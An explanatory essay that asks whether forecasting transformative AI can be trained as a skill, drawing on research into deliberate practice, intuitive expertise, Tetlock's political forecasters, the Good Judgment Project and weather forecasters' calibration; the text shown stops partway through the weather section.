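# Expertise as trained skill, and whether anyone can train to forecast transformative AI

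## What does it mean to call expertise a trained skill?

An influential view in psychology is that experts come to perform a task far better than other people by training for it. They attempt the task, find out how the attempt went, and try again with the error in mind. This cycle is a practice loop, and researchers have studied it in music, chess, sport and the memorising of digit strings. It is much less clear where a practice loop could come from when the task is to forecast an event that has not happened yet and may happen only once, such as the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform the economy. Governments, companies and charities still plan around forecasts of that event, and they tend to ask people they regard as experts.

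A violinist who plays a note flat hears the mistake at once. She knows how the passage should sound, so she can tell what went wrong and roughly by how much, and she can play the bar again dozens of times in a morning. Someone who forecasts in 2026 that AI will probably transform the economy by 2040 gets no such immediate feedback. They may have to wait fourteen years to find out whether they were right, and they won't be able to go back and try the same forecast again.

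### Forecasts and how to score them

Transformative AI means AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined the term roughly this way in 2016. The definition depends on an AI's effects rather than its abilities, so a system could pass every exam and still not count if society stayed much the same.

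A probability forecast gives a stated event a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.8 for rain in a certain town tomorrow. A dry day does not refute that forecast, because 0.8 allows for some dry days. Judging the quality of forecasts therefore takes many of them, and that quality has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so it rains on about 70% of the days to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so her forecasts do not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

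The Brier score reflects both. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$ (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over $N$ questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 on rain scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if it rains and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it does not. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the weather does. Exaggeration does not pay, either. If the chance of rain really is 0.8, an honest forecaster can expect $0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.16$, while one who rounds up to certainty can expect $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.20$. (Brier's own version adds the errors on both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every figure, and some published scores follow him.)

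All of these calculations require resolved questions, meaning questions whose answers are known. Weather forecasters get a new one every day. No questions about the arrival of transformative AI have resolved so far, so it matters a great deal what else could qualify a forecaster as an expert.

### Judging experts by results

Researchers long identified experts by reputation, education, knowledge or length of service, with ten years as a common threshold. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson spent much of his career arguing that these markers are unreliable. *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice* (Ericsson, 2006) collects counterexamples. Physics professors at Berkeley did not consistently outperform students on introductory physics problems. In blind tastings, wine experts were only slightly better than regular drinkers at describing wines and telling them apart. Clinical psychologists'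 length of training and experience was unrelated to their success in treating patients, and general physicians became less accurate at diagnosing heart sounds and X-rays the longer they had been out of training.

His alternative is the performance view, which defines an expert as someone who reproducibly does a task better than others, whatever their credentials. Requiring reproducibility rules out luck, so a single famous prediction does not make someone an expert. The comparison must also use representative tasks, meaning standard tasks that capture what people in the field are supposed to be good at. In chess, the task is choosing the best move in positions from real games between masters.

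This standard is strict, but it applies only to claims about performance. Someone who has spent twenty years on semiconductor supply chains knows a great deal that a newcomer does not, and the performance view is consistent with that. Whether this person also forecasts better than the newcomer is a separate question, which can't be settled without measuring their forecasting. Until someone does, it is premature on Ericsson's terms to call this person an expert, though the label may turn out to be deserved.

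### How practice builds skill

Most people stop improving early. Ericsson estimated that reaching an acceptable level in everyday skills such as typing, tennis or driving usually takes under 50 hours, after which the skill becomes automatic and hard to change deliberately. But people who have stopped improving may still be able to get better. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993) recounts how typesetters with around ten years in the trade improved their job performance by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks once they received bonuses for doing so, a gain that experience alone had not produced.

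According to Ericsson, future experts resist this slide into automatic performance by building mental representations, which are detailed inner models of what they are trying to achieve and what they are actually doing. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) describes how this works for a musician. She imagines the sound she wants, makes a controlled attempt to produce it on her instrument, and compares the result with the sound in her head. She then tries to correct the difference on her next attempt. As her representations become finer, she notices smaller differences, so she always has something left to correct.

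Feedback is therefore useless to a learner who cannot interpret it. Researchers who filmed children of seven to nine practising alone found that they did not recognise their own mistakes. The children played the piece through a few times and barely improved, although every wrong note was audible. A concert pianist works differently. *Beyond 10,000 Hours* (Harwell and Southwick, 2021) describes a study of Gabriella Imreh, who spoke her thoughts aloud while she prepared a difficult concerto. She first sight-read the piece to form an idea of how her performance should sound. Then she went through it measure by measure, deciding on fingering, timing and expression, and marked the score with changes she wanted to try.

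Method matters as much as effort in practice. In early laboratory work by Ericsson and William Chase, a college student of average ability practiced for more than 200 hours and raised the number of random digits he could repeat from about 7 to 79. He had found ways to tie the digits to things he already knew. Another participant only rehearsed the digits and hardly improved.

Deliberate practice is Ericsson's name for the most demanding form of training, and the term has a much narrower meaning than the popular one. Ericsson and Harwell give four criteria:

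1. A well-qualified teacher trains the learner individually, judges what this learner could improve before the next meeting, and recommends techniques of established effectiveness.
2. The teacher can communicate the goal, and the learner can hold that goal in mind during practice.
3. The teacher can describe a practice activity that leads towards the goal and gives the learner immediate feedback on each attempt.
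4. The learner can make repeated, revised attempts that come gradually closer to the goal.

The first criterion depends on existing knowledge, because a teacher can only recommend effective techniques if people in the field have already worked out what they are, as teachers of classical violin have over centuries. Harwell and Southwick therefore restrict deliberate practice to well-developed fields, where the best performers are clearly better than beginners.

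Three other kinds of activity are often given the same name. Purposeful practice has the goal, the concentration and the feedback but no teacher who knows effective training methods, as when a chess player studies a book of master games alone or a darts player works on a weak double. In structured practice, such as a football team's drills, a coach or teacher designs the activity for a group without tailoring it to each member. Naive practice is just doing the activity, such as playing tennis with friends or doing a job as the work comes in. It can offer far fewer chances to work on a weakness than dedicated training does. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer point out that a baseball batter may see 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, perhaps one or two of them relevant to a particular weakness, but several hundred in three hours with a dedicated pitcher.

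### The Berlin violinists and their successors

The theory became famous through a study of 30 violin students at the Music Academy of West Berlin, which takes up much of the 1993 paper. Professors nominated students with the potential for careers as international soloists, and ten of those became the "best" group. Ericsson and colleagues matched them by age and sex with ten "good" violinists from the same department and ten students from the music education department, which had lower admission standards and mostly trained teachers. Results at open competitions were consistent with this ranking, with the best group averaging 2.9 successful entries, the good group 0.6 and the future teachers 0.2.

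The students rated 22 activities for their relevance to playing better, and kept diaries in 15-minute blocks for a week. Practising alone got the highest relevance rating from 27 of the 30 students. It averaged 9.82 out of 10, while playing alone for fun, which can sound much like practice to a listener, averaged 5.67. All three groups spent about the same number of hours a week on music, but they differed in how many of those hours they spent practising alone.

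For the study's main measure, each student estimated from memory their weekly hours of solitary practice for every year since taking up the instrument, and the researchers totaled the hours up to age 18. The totals followed the same order as the ranking. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that practice could largely account for differences in performance, even among elite performers.

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study in Cleveland with 13 violinists in each group. They registered their analyses in advance. They also hid each student's group from the interviewers and the study's purpose from the students, because someone who knows the hypothesis can bias a vague memory of childhood practice towards it.

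| Group | Hours alone by age 18, Berlin (1993) | Hours alone by age 18, Cleveland (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland, the less accomplished violinists had again practiced far fewer hours than the other two groups. The good violinists had practiced more than the best, but the difference was not reliable. Practice explained 26% of the variance in skill, against 48% in Berlin, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the Berlin one compares the top two groups combined with the third, while the Cleveland one compares all three. When Macnamara and Maitra counted only practice that a teacher had designed, it explained 23% of the variance, no more than practice alone did.

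There are reasons to give the Cleveland result less weight. Both samples are small. The Cleveland students had also entered many more competitions than the Berlin ones, so they may have been better players overall, and practice hours may stop separating people near the top. But the original finding was also less solid than its reputation. Ericsson later published the uncertainty around the best group's average, which ran from 2,894 to 11,926 hours, and the good group's average fell well within that range. Neither study was an experiment in which students were assigned to practise more or less. Gifted children may practise more because it goes well, and the 1993 design could not test that possibility.

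The "10,000-hour rule", which the journalist Malcolm Gladwell drew from the Berlin study, has even weaker support. Ericsson rejected the idea that a fixed number of hours makes someone an expert, and thought that winning an international piano competition took roughly 25,000.

### How much does practice explain?

Arguments about practice usually depend on "variance explained", the square of the correlation between hours of practice and performance. It ranges from 0%, where knowing a person's hours would not help you predict how well she performs relative to others, to 100%, where you could predict it exactly.

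Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies in 2014 and found that practice explained 14% of the variance in performance overall. It explained 26% in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions. A later correction changed these five figures slightly, to 24, 23, 20, 5 and 1%. They concluded that practice is important, but less so than Ericsson had claimed.

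Ericsson and Harwell replied that most of those 88 studies had not measured deliberate practice. One, on nurse education, counted hours at lectures and seminars. Another recorded athletes' activities separately, but Macnamara and her co-authors combined the results for all of them, from watching the sport on television to individual instruction with a coach. Ericsson and Harwell therefore kept only results that met three criteria: the study measured reproducibly superior performance, the practice was aimed at improving that performance, and the practice was solitary or individually supervised. Fourteen results met all three, and the average correlation between practice and performance was 0.54, which accounts for 29% of the variance in performance.

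They then corrected for error in the measurements. People misremember how much they practised, and performance varies from day to day, and both kinds of noise drag a correlation down. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where 1 would mean a perfect measure. Ericsson and Harwell assumed 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance:

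$$\frac{0.54}{\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.8}} \approx 0.78, \qquad 0.78^2 \approx 61\%$$

So the headline figure of 61% depends heavily on two guesses. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, noted that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 to 0.8. If both values are set to 0.8, the 61% falls to 46%. Their larger complaint is that the definition of deliberate practice keeps changing. Ericsson had at one time rejected 87 of their 88 studies as not being about deliberate practice, including his own work on darts and spelling bees, which he had previously cited in support of the theory. In the reanalysis, practice with a teacher did not predict performance significantly better than practice without one (correlations of 0.56 and 0.51), although the teacher is supposed to be what makes deliberate practice the gold standard.

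The critics are more convincing on the numbers and the shifting definition. But Ericsson and Harwell make a fair point that an average over lectures, television and one-to-one coaching doesn't describe any one of those activities. Hours are also a crude measure. In one study of pianists, the older experts had practiced for about 57,700 hours and the young experts for about 17,900, yet the older group played no better, because much of their later practice had only maintained what they could already do.

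Both sides agree that people acquire expertise gradually through training and that training can produce massive improvements, which Hambrick and colleagues call uncontroversial. They disagree about what explains differences in skill between people. All the masters in one Buenos Aires chess club had practised, but they needed anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours to reach that level, so hours clearly don't determine who becomes good or how fast. Improvement within a person is more relevant to whether anyone can train to forecast, and nobody disputes that it happens, at least for tasks like chess where a practice loop exists.

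The figure for professions, less than 1%, needs careful reading because forecasting the course of AI looks more like a profession than a game. Across the studies in that group, the hours that researchers counted as practice barely predicted which professionals performed better. This doesn't prove that practice does little for professionals. Hambrick and colleagues explain why such a result is compatible with large individual gains. If weaker performers train more to catch up, they can all improve while the correlation across the group stays at zero or even turns negative.

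More basically, no result from the professions passed Ericsson and Harwell's three tests. By their standard, then, the low figure does not measure how deliberate or purposeful practice affects professionals. This doesn't help Ericsson's side much either, because the theory was meant to explain expert performance in general, and this body of evidence had no qualifying case from ordinary professional work.

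### The Dreyfus model

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and a mathematician at Berkeley, proposed a rival account of how skill develops. They set it out in a 1980 report for the US Air Force and gave it its familiar form in *Mind over Machine* (1986), much of which attacks the rule-based AI programs of the time. They claimed that a learner passes through five stages, and used learning to drive as an example.

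The novice driver follows rules that need no experience to apply, such as changing gear at a certain speed. The advanced beginner starts to notice things that no rule captures, such as how the engine sounds when it is time to shift up. By the competent stage there are too many such things to attend to, so the driver chooses a goal, attends to what matters for it, and feels responsible for the outcome. The proficient driver sees immediately, on a wet bend, that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off, whereas the expert eases off without having to decide.

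On this view, experts stop using rules and rely on intuition, recognising what a situation calls for from thousands of earlier ones. They are not simply applying the beginner's rules quickly and unconsciously. As evidence, the Dreyfus brothers reported a demonstration in which the chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers read to him at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move, and still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The model spread widely, above all in nursing, where Patricia Benner based a theory of clinical skill on it.

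The main objection is that nobody has tied the stages to measured performance. The model rests on descriptions of what skill feels like, on interviews, and on demonstrations like Kaplan's, which involved one player. The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy argued in 2009 that there is little evidence for distinct stages, and Adolfo Peña raised similar doubts in 2010 about the model's use in medical training. No standard test places a person at "proficient", and no set of scores shows learners crossing from one stage to the next. Ericsson found that when researchers tracked performance on standard tests over months and years, it improved gradually, without sudden jumps. A defender could fairly reply that the stages were only ever meant as rough divisions of a gradual progression, but then it is unclear what observation would count against them.

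The two accounts also conflict over what a mature expert is like. The Dreyfus brothers regard effortless, automatic performance as the highest stage of skill. Ericsson regards it as the point where ordinary drivers stop improving, and he argues that experts keep improving because they can still inspect and change what they do. His evidence is that expert performers can describe their planning when researchers ask them to think aloud, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that expertise is pure intuition. The brothers did allow that experts reflect on their intuitions when they have time, so the two accounts are closer than they first appear. The remaining difference is that the Dreyfus model provides no way to check whether an expert's judgments are right. A forecaster could have every mark of the fifth stage, including the instant grasp of a situation and the feeling that the answer is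 obvious, and still be wrong most of the time.

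## When does experience produce skill, and when only confidence?

The feeling that an answer is obvious sometimes comes from real skill. Gary Klein had spent years studying firefighters whose quick judgments were usually good. Daniel Kahneman had run experiments in which people, including some who had written statistics textbooks, trusted their intuitions and got things wrong. The two psychologists expected to disagree when they compared their views, but they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), names two conditions that must both hold before an expert's intuition deserves trust.

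### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

One condition is environmental validity, meaning that the person making a judgment can observe cues that reliably predict what happens next. A burning building, for example, very probably shows early signs that it is about to collapse. The other condition is an adequate chance to learn these regularities, which takes long practice and quick, clear feedback.

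Both conditions follow from Herbert Simon's view, which Kahneman and Klein adopt, that intuition is a form of recognition. A cue brings back a memory, and the memory supplies the answer. Klein found that fire commanders usually considered only one option, though he had expected them to choose between two. A plausible action came to mind from fires they had fought or imagined, and they pictured themselves carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the action or moved on to another.

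Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit showed the same kind of skill. They could pick out infants who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified the cues they were using. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then became the basis of a training programme. The nurses had seen enough sick infants to learn real signs of infection.

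Stock pickers may have just as much experience, but they can't learn anything comparable from it. If public information reliably predicted the price of a share, buyers would already have acted on it and the price would have moved. A trader can therefore watch the market for thirty years, with prompt feedback every day, and still have no skill at picking shares.

An environment can be valid and still uncertain. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but they get better at spotting favourable bets with practice. Skilled people can also face conditions unlike those in which they learned. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structure has lost its heat shielding, where years of experience with ordinary fires may be a poor guide.

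### Why confidence does not settle the matter

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and watched them in field tests. He felt that he knew each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate, an effect he called the illusion of validity.

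Confidence tends to depend on how coherent the evidence is, even when the evidence is poor. Five reports that all repeat one rumour make a coherent story. People also can't feel whether an intuition comes from long experience or from a mental shortcut, because both simply come to mind. So a firefighter and a stock picker may feel equally sure, and an observer deciding which of them to believe has to look at the task and at each person's history of learning it.

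People skilled at one task easily overestimate their ability at a related one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm among professionals. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will do well commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. An intelligence analyst may grow confident from plenty of feedback on her short-term judgments about a conflict, while feedback on her long-term judgments arrives late and is hard to interpret.

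Some professionals do seem to know their limits. Klein's examples are engineers, logistics specialists and weather forecasters, who tend to decline questions outside their competence. But they work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Their confidence may well be informative, but only because the two conditions already hold in their fields, so it isn't evidence that the conditions hold in other fields.

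### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment kind when feedback is prompt and accurate, and wicked when it is late, missing or misleading. In one of his examples, an early twentieth-century physician had frequent hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands. The patients he suspected did then fall ill, but because he was infecting them, so more experience of this kind could only have made him more confident.

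Good feedback is not enough either. Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, point out that a roulette player learns immediately and accurately where every ball lands. Hogarth's definition makes that a kind environment, but a balanced wheel has no pattern to learn. They therefore treat the regularity of the task and the quality of the feedback as separate matters. The distinction is useful in practice because people can often improve the feedback but can't make the world more regular. They suspect that mid- to long-range political forecasting has only weak regularities and too few cases from which to learn them. They compare it to mastering a chess opening from a handful of games.

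James Shanteau had earlier tried to say which tasks allow expertise to develop. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and cognitive researchers at people in static fields such as physics. His review credited livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, among others, with real expertise. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts had performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists, because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Shanteau then set out the features that went with each result:

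| Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same (static) | The thing judged changes (dynamic) |
| Experts judge things | Experts judge how people behave |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree on what they are looking at |
| Outcomes are fairly easy to predict | Outcomes are hard to predict |
| People accept that experts will make some mistakes | People expect experts to make almost none |
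| Much the same task comes up again and again | Each task is different |
| Experts find out how they did | Experts don't find out how they did |
| Experts can analyse the problem objectively | Experts have only subjective analysis to go on |
| Experts can split the problem into parts | Experts have to judge the problem as a whole |
| Experts often use decision aids | Experts seldom use decision aids |

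A plausible reason for the entry about errors is that people who expect some mistakes can admit and study them, whereas people who are supposed never to be wrong have reason to explain them away. The list can't yield a score for a profession, because it has no weights and several entries overlap. Shanteau also drew it up after seeing which experts did well, so it summarizes a pattern but doesn't test it. Still, political forecasting falls in the right-hand column on nearly every row, which makes it hard to argue that experience there produces skill.

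### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They included journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts. He asked them, for instance, whether Quebec would secede from Canada and whether apartheid would end peacefully. In the usual format, as Collins describes it in *Expert Political Judgment*, they rated each of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. For GDP growth, the outcomes might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

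A press account quoted on the blog ayjay (2010) gives the total as 82,361 predictions. That figure probably counts the rating of each outcome separately. With three ratings per question, it would represent about 27,450 forecasts.

Tetlock published the results in 2005. As a group, the experts did so poorly that people often sum up the study by saying they were no better than a chimp throwing darts. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) notes that a small subset beat chance slightly. Tetlock called them foxes, who know many things, in contrast to hedgehogs, who know one big thing and try to fit events to it.

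*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that comparing the experts with chance was unfair. Caplan argued that Tetlock picked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, so the experts got no credit for ruling out absurd ones, such as GDP growing by a million per cent. Berkeley undergraduates, who represented people without expertise, did very badly on the same questions. This qualifies Kahneman and Klein's statement that the experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers. Some knowledge of politics evidently helped, but specialist knowledge did not seem to add much.

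Even if Caplan's objection holds, the experts still did poorly compared with simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past without any expert knowledge. According to Collins, an observer who knew how often each outcome usually occurred would have done better to predict the most common one without further thought.

A crude rule can beat someone who knows far more, in large part because the rule is consistent. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test. He then built a statistical model of each clinician, using the weight the clinician appeared to give each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The models had no extra information, but they applied the same weights every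 time, and the clinicians did not. When cues are weak, a person's inconsistency can easily reduce accuracy more than her extra knowledge improves it.

Kahneman and Klein drew a stronger conclusion from Tetlock's study. They classed long-term political forecasting as an environment of roughly zero validity and called the task "simply impossible". In support, they asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. That is a good argument about the course of a century, but Tetlock's results don't show that long-term political forecasting is impossible. If validity were exactly zero, extrapolation rules could beat the experts only by luck, so the rules' success suggests that there were some weak regularities and that the experts failed to use them well. The experts' working conditions would not have taught them to, because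 their forecasts were rarely scored.

### The Good Judgment Project

The scores came from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. Five university-based teams competed for four years to forecast world events most accurately. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions were about events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose ones where a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

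Its leaders also built experiments into their entry. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which 199 questions closed. The first year began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive training or not, and to work alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, in a team, or in a prediction market. Forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed, which took 102 days on average. They received a flat payment for taking part, and a leader board showed them their scores.

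The most successful training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to find a set of similar past cases (a reference class) and use how often the event happened in them (its base rate) as a first estimate. They also learned to average estimates from several sources and watch for overconfidence. One question, posed in September 2011, was whether a lethal confrontation would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Even a sound method can do badly on a single question, and trained teams scored worse on this one than untrained individuals did.

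Over many questions the training paid off. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the experiment through all four years and found that trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than the control group, from less than an hour of instruction. Teams helped more. Mellers and colleagues give these average scores for the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

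| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

(They used Brier's original version, so a forecaster who always says 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.) In the middle weeks, training alone lowered an individual's score by about 8% and teamwork alone by about 18%. Within teams, training made a difference only in those weeks. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so the raw averages aren't perfectly comparable, but Mellers and colleagues found the same advantages for training and teams after adjusting for question difficulty.

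Superforecasters are the project's name for the top 2% of the first year, 60 people whom the researchers put into five elite teams. In the first week of a question, they were already about as accurate as untrained individuals were in the last. To see where such an advantage comes from, Mellers and colleagues split the Brier score into parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2 \;+\; \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

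Here $n_k$ is the number of forecasts that gave the probability $f_k$, $\bar{o}_k$ is the share of those events that happened, and $\bar{o}$ is the share of all $N$ events that happened. The first term is calibration error, and the second is discrimination, which lowers the score. The third depends only on how variable the events are. The forecaster who says 0.3 every morning in a place where it rains three days in ten gets zero on the first two terms, so scores $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. Training, teams and elite teams improved both calibration and discrimination, but the superforecasters' lead came largely from discrimination.

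### Practice, instruction or selection?

These results show that some people forecast political events better than others and that an intervention can improve people's forecasts. They are much weaker evidence that anyone got better by practising.

The training effect seems to come from instruction. Chang and colleagues found that trained forecasters were already ahead at the start of the first year and still ahead at the end, and the same was true in later years. Experience of the tournament did little by itself. People who returned for another year, after seeing their scores on the previous year's questions, were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Returning was voluntary, so one would expect the returners to be keener forecasters and to have some advantage even if experience had taught them nothing.

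Chang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that practice matters, because people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate in the first three years. It is doubtful whether this counts as practice, since a forecaster who updates a forecast before the question resolves cannot be correcting an error revealed by the outcome. She is taking in new information, and later forecasts are usually easier. The scores in the table fall steadily from the first week to the last in every group. Both trained and untrained forecasters did become more accurate over a tournament year. Some of that may be learning, but some is probably because the deadlines were closer.

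Selection clearly contributed a great deal to the project's success. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, lists finding talented people as a source of that success, separate from training them. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which also came out of the project, reports that the best forecasters scored higher on tests of reasoning and open-mindedness, knew more about politics, and regarded forecasting as a skill that required deliberate practice. They can't have meant this in Ericsson's strict sense, since no teacher was setting them individual exercises. Their belief that their skill came from practice also doesn't show that it did.

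The superforecasters' record over time is the best evidence that they were not just lucky. If luck had decided who came top in the first year, the same people should have slipped back towards the average in the next (regression to the mean). *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), the fullest account of their record, reports that they kept their high accuracy for two years running, across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. However, the researchers had put them in elite teams, where they worked much harder than members of regular teams, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6. Some of them may have been lucky in the first year and then improved enough in their new teams to hide it. To find out, the researchers would have had to leave a random half of the top performers where they were, but they moved all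 60. Mellers and her co-authors conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", which is fair, but these data cannot show how large each part is.

### Watson's slow expertise

The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson regards political forecasters as a problem for the practice theory, because he accepts that some of them are experts but doesn't see how they could have practised. In *Expertise*, on The Brains Blog, he argues that nobody can recreate the background to a political event for practice, or break forecasting into parts and drill them as a violinist drills bowing. The forecaster gets no strong feedback beyond whether the event happened within the forecast period.

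Watson's solution is to distinguish two kinds of expertise, named after the two modes of thought that Kahneman popularised. System 1 is fast and automatic, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. In a kind environment, slow and attentive practice eventually produces fast, fluent performance, which Watson calls System 1 expertise. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes this change in learner drivers, much as the Dreyfus brothers did. In a wicked environment, Watson thinks experts must learn to slow down. His main example is internal medicine, where senior doctors repeatedly make residents give explicit reasons for a decision and consider alternatives. Statistical habits, such as starting from base rates and updating regularly, also help, as does consulting people with different views. Watson calls this System 2 expertise and believes that good forecasters have it.

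Much of the evidence from the tournament fits this account. The training taught base rates, and when Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to label their reasoning, forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate, but those that relied on the political part of the course were not. Teams combined different views and did better. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* also reports that people who deliberated for longer tended to be more accurate, which we wouldn't expect if forecasting worked the way a nurse recognizes a sick infant.

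But Watson took his list of statistical habits and diverse perspectives from Tetlock's book about the tournament, so successful forecasters' use of them is hardly an independent test. The link with deliberation is a correlation, and keen forecasters may both think longer and follow the news more closely. Watson's claim that forecasting can't be broken into parts also looks too strong. The 45-minute course broke it into parts, including finding a reference class, averaging estimates and checking for overconfidence, and researchers can score calibration separately from discrimination. No one in the tournament drilled these parts for years as a violinist would, but that doesn't show such practice is impossible.

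He may also be wrong about which environments are wicked. He includes firefighting, which Kahneman and Klein used as an example of experience building sound intuition. The tournament was kinder than the environment Tetlock's pundits worked in, since forecasters answered dozens of questions a year and saw their scores. If slow expertise develops through long immersion, as it does for hospital residents, it is hard to see why less than an hour of teaching produced an immediate gain while an extra year of forecasting added nothing measurable.

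Most of the results have a simpler explanation. Political events up to about a year ahead have some weak regularities, and people who reason case by case use them inconsistently. A base rate makes their judgment more consistent, much as Goldberg's models did for the clinicians, and able, hard-working people apply it better than others do. Watson describes well how such people think, but explains less about how they became good at it. People who reason slowly also still need feedback. Tetlock and Mellers could score forecasts on questions that had resolved, so they could show that their 45 minutes of advice worked. A forecaster with no such questions can still give explicit reasons and ask other people for theirs, but she can't find out which reasons are good.

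## How did weather forecasters become well calibrated?

Weather forecasters make many forecasts that are soon resolved. When a forecaster in the United States gives a 30% chance of rain for tomorrow, "rain" means at least 0.01 inch (a quarter of a millimetre) at a given place during a given period, usually twelve hours. The official rain gauge shows whether that much fell as soon as the period ends, and by then she has already made her next few forecasts.

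*Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports that the Travelers Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1955. The agency that is now the National Weather Service tried them in Los Angeles and San Francisco soon afterwards, and introduced them nationwide in 1965. A phrase such as "rain is likely" is hard to score because it doesn't commit the forecaster to a particular frequency. With numbers, anyone can count how many of the days given a 30% forecast were wet.

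Weather forecasters make many forecasts in a short time. In an experiment at the Weather Service's St. Louis office, 14 forecasters worked 257 shifts between November 1972 and March 1973 and made forecasts for three twelve-hour periods on each shift. They produced 771 sets of forecasts in under five months, and the busiest forecaster made 159 of them. By comparison, 199 questions closed in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project's tournament.

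### Calibration in Denver, St. Louis and the whole country

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed experiments and everyday public forecasts and concluded that weather forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for both precipitation and temperature.

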